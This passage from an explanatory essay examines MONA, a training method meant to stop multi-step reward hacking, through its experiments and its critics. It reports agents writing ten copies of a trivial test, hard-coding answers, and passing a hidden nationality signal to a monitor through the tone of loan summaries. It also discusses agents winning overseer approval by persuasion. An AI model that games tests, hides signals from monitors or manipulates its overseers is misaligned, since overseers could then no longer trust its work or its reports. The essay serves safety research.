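| Ten varied lists | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| One sorted list, ten times | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they raise the pass rate by more than they lower the overseer's score. Under MONA, the pass rate doesn't affect the credit for the tests, so training favours the varied ones if the overseer scores them even slightly higher. The overseer can do this without realising that easy tests are the first half of a cheat.

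Process reward models, which score the steps of a maths solution, don't give this protection by themselves. In the example, ordinary training can also give the tests their own score, but it still rewards the cheat because the reward for the code counts towards the tests as well.

MONA is designed to change which policy is best, whereas the potential-based bonuses of 1999 leave the best policy unchanged even when it is a reward hack.

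### Ten copies of the same test

Farquhar and colleagues ran this coding task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model now well behind the best. They used 1,149 short Python problems, 649 of them for training, and trained ten agents with each method. Another copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, with no mention in its instructions of how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the code was the share of tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character. Because the model was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

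The score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the code. With the invented figures above, an overseer who gave the easy tests zero would have lowered the agent's reward by 0.09, while the higher pass rate raised it by 0.4. Disapproval alone therefore could not have deterred an agent under ordinary training from writing easy tests.

After about 500 training steps, the agents under ordinary training were cheating heavily. On a list-sorting problem, one wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. Calling Python's sorting function to solve the problem properly would have added only eight characters, but they would have reduced the reward by 0.016. Later in training, the agents usually repeated one test and returned a fixed answer.

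The agents given ordinary training scored well on the tests they wrote themselves but badly on better tests that the researchers had held out. The MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but higher on the held-out ones. Both groups had the same overseer and rewards, and both sometimes tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this strategy.

In an interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, why the MONA agents hadn't written easy tests anyway. An overseer who checks only correctness would score an easy test as highly as a demanding one, so MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either. Lindner replied that the model didn't start out writing trivial tests and that nothing in MONA would push it towards them. He also thought the judging model had probably scored more comprehensive tests higher, although it wasn't instructed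 to. The researchers had not tried rewarding correctness alone.

That experiment would be worth running, because a strict check of correctness might even favour easy tests, which are harder to get wrong. One MONA agent wrote an ambitious test for a program that capitalises the first and last letters of every word, but gave the wrong answer for the word "is". Lindner argues that a real overseer would resemble the judging model, since a person would also find ten copies of one test odd. That seems right for this cheat, but subtler ones may not look odd.

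### Loan summaries with a hidden signal

The second experiment used invented loan applications that gave each applicant's nationality, income, expenses and a few other details. The principal wanted decisions that ignored nationality, but Farquhar and colleagues arranged the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. A rule based on whether income exceeded expenses gave the same answer only 70 per cent of the time.

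The agent first summarised the application, and a monitor deducted up to 1 if the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality. The agent then saw only its own summary and accepted or rejected the applicant, earning 1 for a correct decision and losing 1 for a wrong one. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

In five runs of each method, the MONA agents reached roughly this limit, while the agents under ordinary training went well beyond it. The monitor rarely penalized either group, with average penalties below 0.002. To find out how the ordinarily trained agents exceeded the limit, the researchers swapped only the nationalities on the applications. Those agents' decisions became much worse, while the MONA agents' decisions didn't change.

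The signal was in the tone of the summaries. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. Neither summary of her application mentioned her nationality, but the one written when the application described her as Welsh praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the one written when it described her as English warned that she had very little disposable income.

A developer can get hidden reasoning without penalising open reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the monitor's sign by mistake, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the agent still conveyed nationality through tone. This is evidence against the idea that the agent learned to hide the signal from the monitor. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that it learned to work around this habit during training.

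Under MONA, a summary earned only the monitor's score, so the agent gained nothing by slanting it or by making it useful. A blank page would have scored as well as a useful summary. The agent presumably kept listing income and expenses because it had done so before training. On a task the model couldn't already do fairly well, the overseer would have had to reward useful details too.

In a simple grid world with longer tasks, Farquhar and colleagues again found that agents learned to interfere with the monitoring under ordinary training but not under MONA.

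### Forecasts that let the outcome back in

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer produces the forecast | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally and asks whether the action would help | Excludes plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
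| Judges how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Excludes plans that the overseer can't follow |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a hack to score well and not say why |
| Actually finishes the task from that point and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator return |
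| Has the agent finish the task for real | Identical to ordinary training |

They expect that judging the action's usefulness will often be the best choice, and they used it in the main experiments. They also tested having someone else finish the task. A copy of the model that training didn't change made each loan decision from the agent's summary, and the result determined the summary's approval. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries again, this time to steer the copy's decisions.

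This also rules out the automatic step labels that maths researchers use, since those come from counting right answers.

A prediction market has a less obvious version of the same problem. Traders who noticed the slanted wording would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if A equals the reward the best policy would go on to collect, MONA finds a policy that is optimal under the ordinary return. When the reward is faulty, that policy may be a reward hack. An overseer therefore has to forecast whether an action will help the principal rather than how much reward will be recorded.

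However, an overseer who never learns from outcomes can be sincerely wrong, as doctors were about suppressing extra heartbeats before CAST. Developers who use MONA can still measure outcomes, as the researchers did with their held-out tests, but revising the overseer's standards in response to those measurements is risky.

Suppose a bank notices which summaries led to profitable loans and tells its overseer to approve more like them. If slanted summaries did best, the overseer will start to reward slanting, and the bank will have recreated ordinary training in a slower form. The bank could investigate why those loans did well before it changes the overseer's standards, but this would help only if the investigator could find the signal. The MONA experiments don't test an overseer who learns this way.

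### Winning approval in a single step

Approval is also a proxy, and an agent can pursue it without achieving what the overseer wants. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, but not the incentive to influence the approval for the current action. An agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about what the action will do.

Agents also cheated within a single step in the coding task. After writing reasonable tests, an agent sometimes wrote code that listed each test input with its expected answer. The penalty for length removed the incentive to do this, so the fix came from changing the reward, not from MONA.

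In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that this is still progress. A single action gives an agent fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation than a long plan does, and a developer can choose steps small enough to limit the damage from any one of them. A long plan can also lead the agent into situations no human has seen, where the overseer's judgement is least reliable. They expect a single-step hack to produce useless behaviour more often than dangerous behaviour.

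The size of a step therefore matters a great deal. The paper recommends using the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For an agent that operates a computer, one click may be too small to judge, but if training treated a whole afternoon's work as a single step, the agent could carry out a multi-step hack within it.

Filan raised a further objection, which he credits to the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer who forecasts the future has to imagine an outcome, and an agent can exploit that. Suppose an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines a book that will sell well and approves, without realising that the book will turn out to be propaganda. By approving, the overseer rewards the first step of a long plan that nobody wanted.

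Lindner accepts that a very capable system might make a bad strategy look good, but argues that MONA doesn't reward the strategy for eventually succeeding, and that the hacks an agent is likely to stumble on will usually look worse to an overseer than an honest plan. This is reassuring about hacks an agent finds by accident, but less so about an agent that has become good at persuasion, since training on approval rewards whatever convinces the overseer. The simulated prosecutor that fabricated evidence learned under a similar reward, for changing a juror's mind. Letting the agent explain its actions would give the overseer better information, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it would also make single-step hacking more likely.

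### What the overseer can't foresee

The main drawback of MONA is that an agent can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would have discouraged it. This would only have made AlphaGo worse, because the rules of Go define winning perfectly. But when the reward may be faulty, a high-scoring move that the overseer doesn't understand could be either brilliant or a way of exploiting the reward.

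Suppose, using invented figures, that a plan the overseer understands is worth 10. Ordinary training finds plans that the overseer doesn't understand, which are worth 15 if they are as good as they look and −100 if they are hacks. MONA is then the better choice if more than about 4.3 per cent of those plans are hacks. But an overseer who can't tell the good plans from the hacks can't measure that percentage.

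Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, argues that training a very advanced AI this way could leave it unable to accomplish anything significant. He was criticising an earlier version of the idea, but one of MONA's authors has confirmed that the two are the same. Byrnes compares the agent to an employee who, before sending each email, believes that the world is about to end and that the boss will then judge the email. Such an employee would care how the email looks but not whether anyone replies.

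Byrnes's first difficulty is that the overseer may lack the context to judge an action. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be the right question, but to distinguish it from a million similar questions that lead nowhere, the overseer might need to repeat much of the design work.

Actions that gather information are even harder to judge. The AI might propose buying a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The overseer can't tell whether the AI is really unsure, so training rewards purchases that look informative to the overseer, whether or not the AI learns anything from them.

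In the discussion below their post, Farquhar and colleagues are more hopeful about everyday tasks. If the task is to book a table, an overseer who sees the history of the attempt might wrongly approve a click on the restaurant's menu. The overseer would then approve going back, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. The researchers would probably also show the overseer the immediate result of each click, which seems safe and would prevent many silly mistakes. For longer tasks, one participant suggests having AI models debate each step in front of a human judge.

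These replies work better for tasks like booking a table than for tasks like designing an aeroplane. The experiments didn't include debate, which might give the overseer some of the missing context. Byrnes notes that his criticism assumes future AI will learn rather like a human brain, and that it might not apply to language models.

Another participant asked why a developer wouldn't let the overseer choose the actions. The theoretical reason is that judging an action is often easier than thinking of one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly forecasts how much reward an expert would collect from the next state onwards, a MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. At every step, the agent can choose a better action than the expert would, whereas an agent that imitates the expert can at best match it.

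The experimental evidence is weaker. The coding agents improved on the held-out tests, but they started with instructions to program badly and their overseer did not, so their improvement doesn't show that an agent can surpass its overseer. The loan agents also improved, with the same model as agent and monitor, but the reward for their second step was based on the correct decisions, not the monitor's judgement.

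### A goal the training never rewarded

Byrnes agrees that judging proposals before anyone carries them out stops training from strengthening a harmful habit because it happened to work. But he thinks goal misgeneralisation is just as serious a problem. An agent that learns to predict what an overseer will approve must also learn to predict the future, and it may come to pursue some future result for its own sake, as the maze agent did with keys. The approvals wouldn't correct this as long as pursuing that result also led to approved actions.

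Holden Karnofsky, who explained the idea to Byrnes, thinks this is noticeably less likely than an agent learning harmful goals because training rewarded the results of pursuing them. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee safe behavior. An agent with goals of its own could still take an action now that commits it to a harmful plan later.

### Evidence since the first paper

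In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the AI systems of the time because they thought serious reward hacking was rare and developers could patch it when it appeared. Their claim that it was rare soon became outdated. Rogero writes that modern agents often cheat, and sometimes mention the instructions against cheating while ignoring them.

This is a stronger reason to work on MONA than to use it. Developers can still recognise much of the cheating they find in coding agents, and MONA wouldn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, as hard-coding an answer can. MONA would be more relevant to an agent that quietly weakens a test early in a project and benefits hours later.

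There is little independent evidence on MONA. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data DeepMind released from the grid world. Agents ended up hacking the reward 91.5 per cent of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA, where they behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. This confirms the published comparison, but Heath did not rerun the original training.

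The overseer in those results had perfect foresight, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best agent never hacked the reward, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, and an agent that fails so often has little opportunity to hack. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back.
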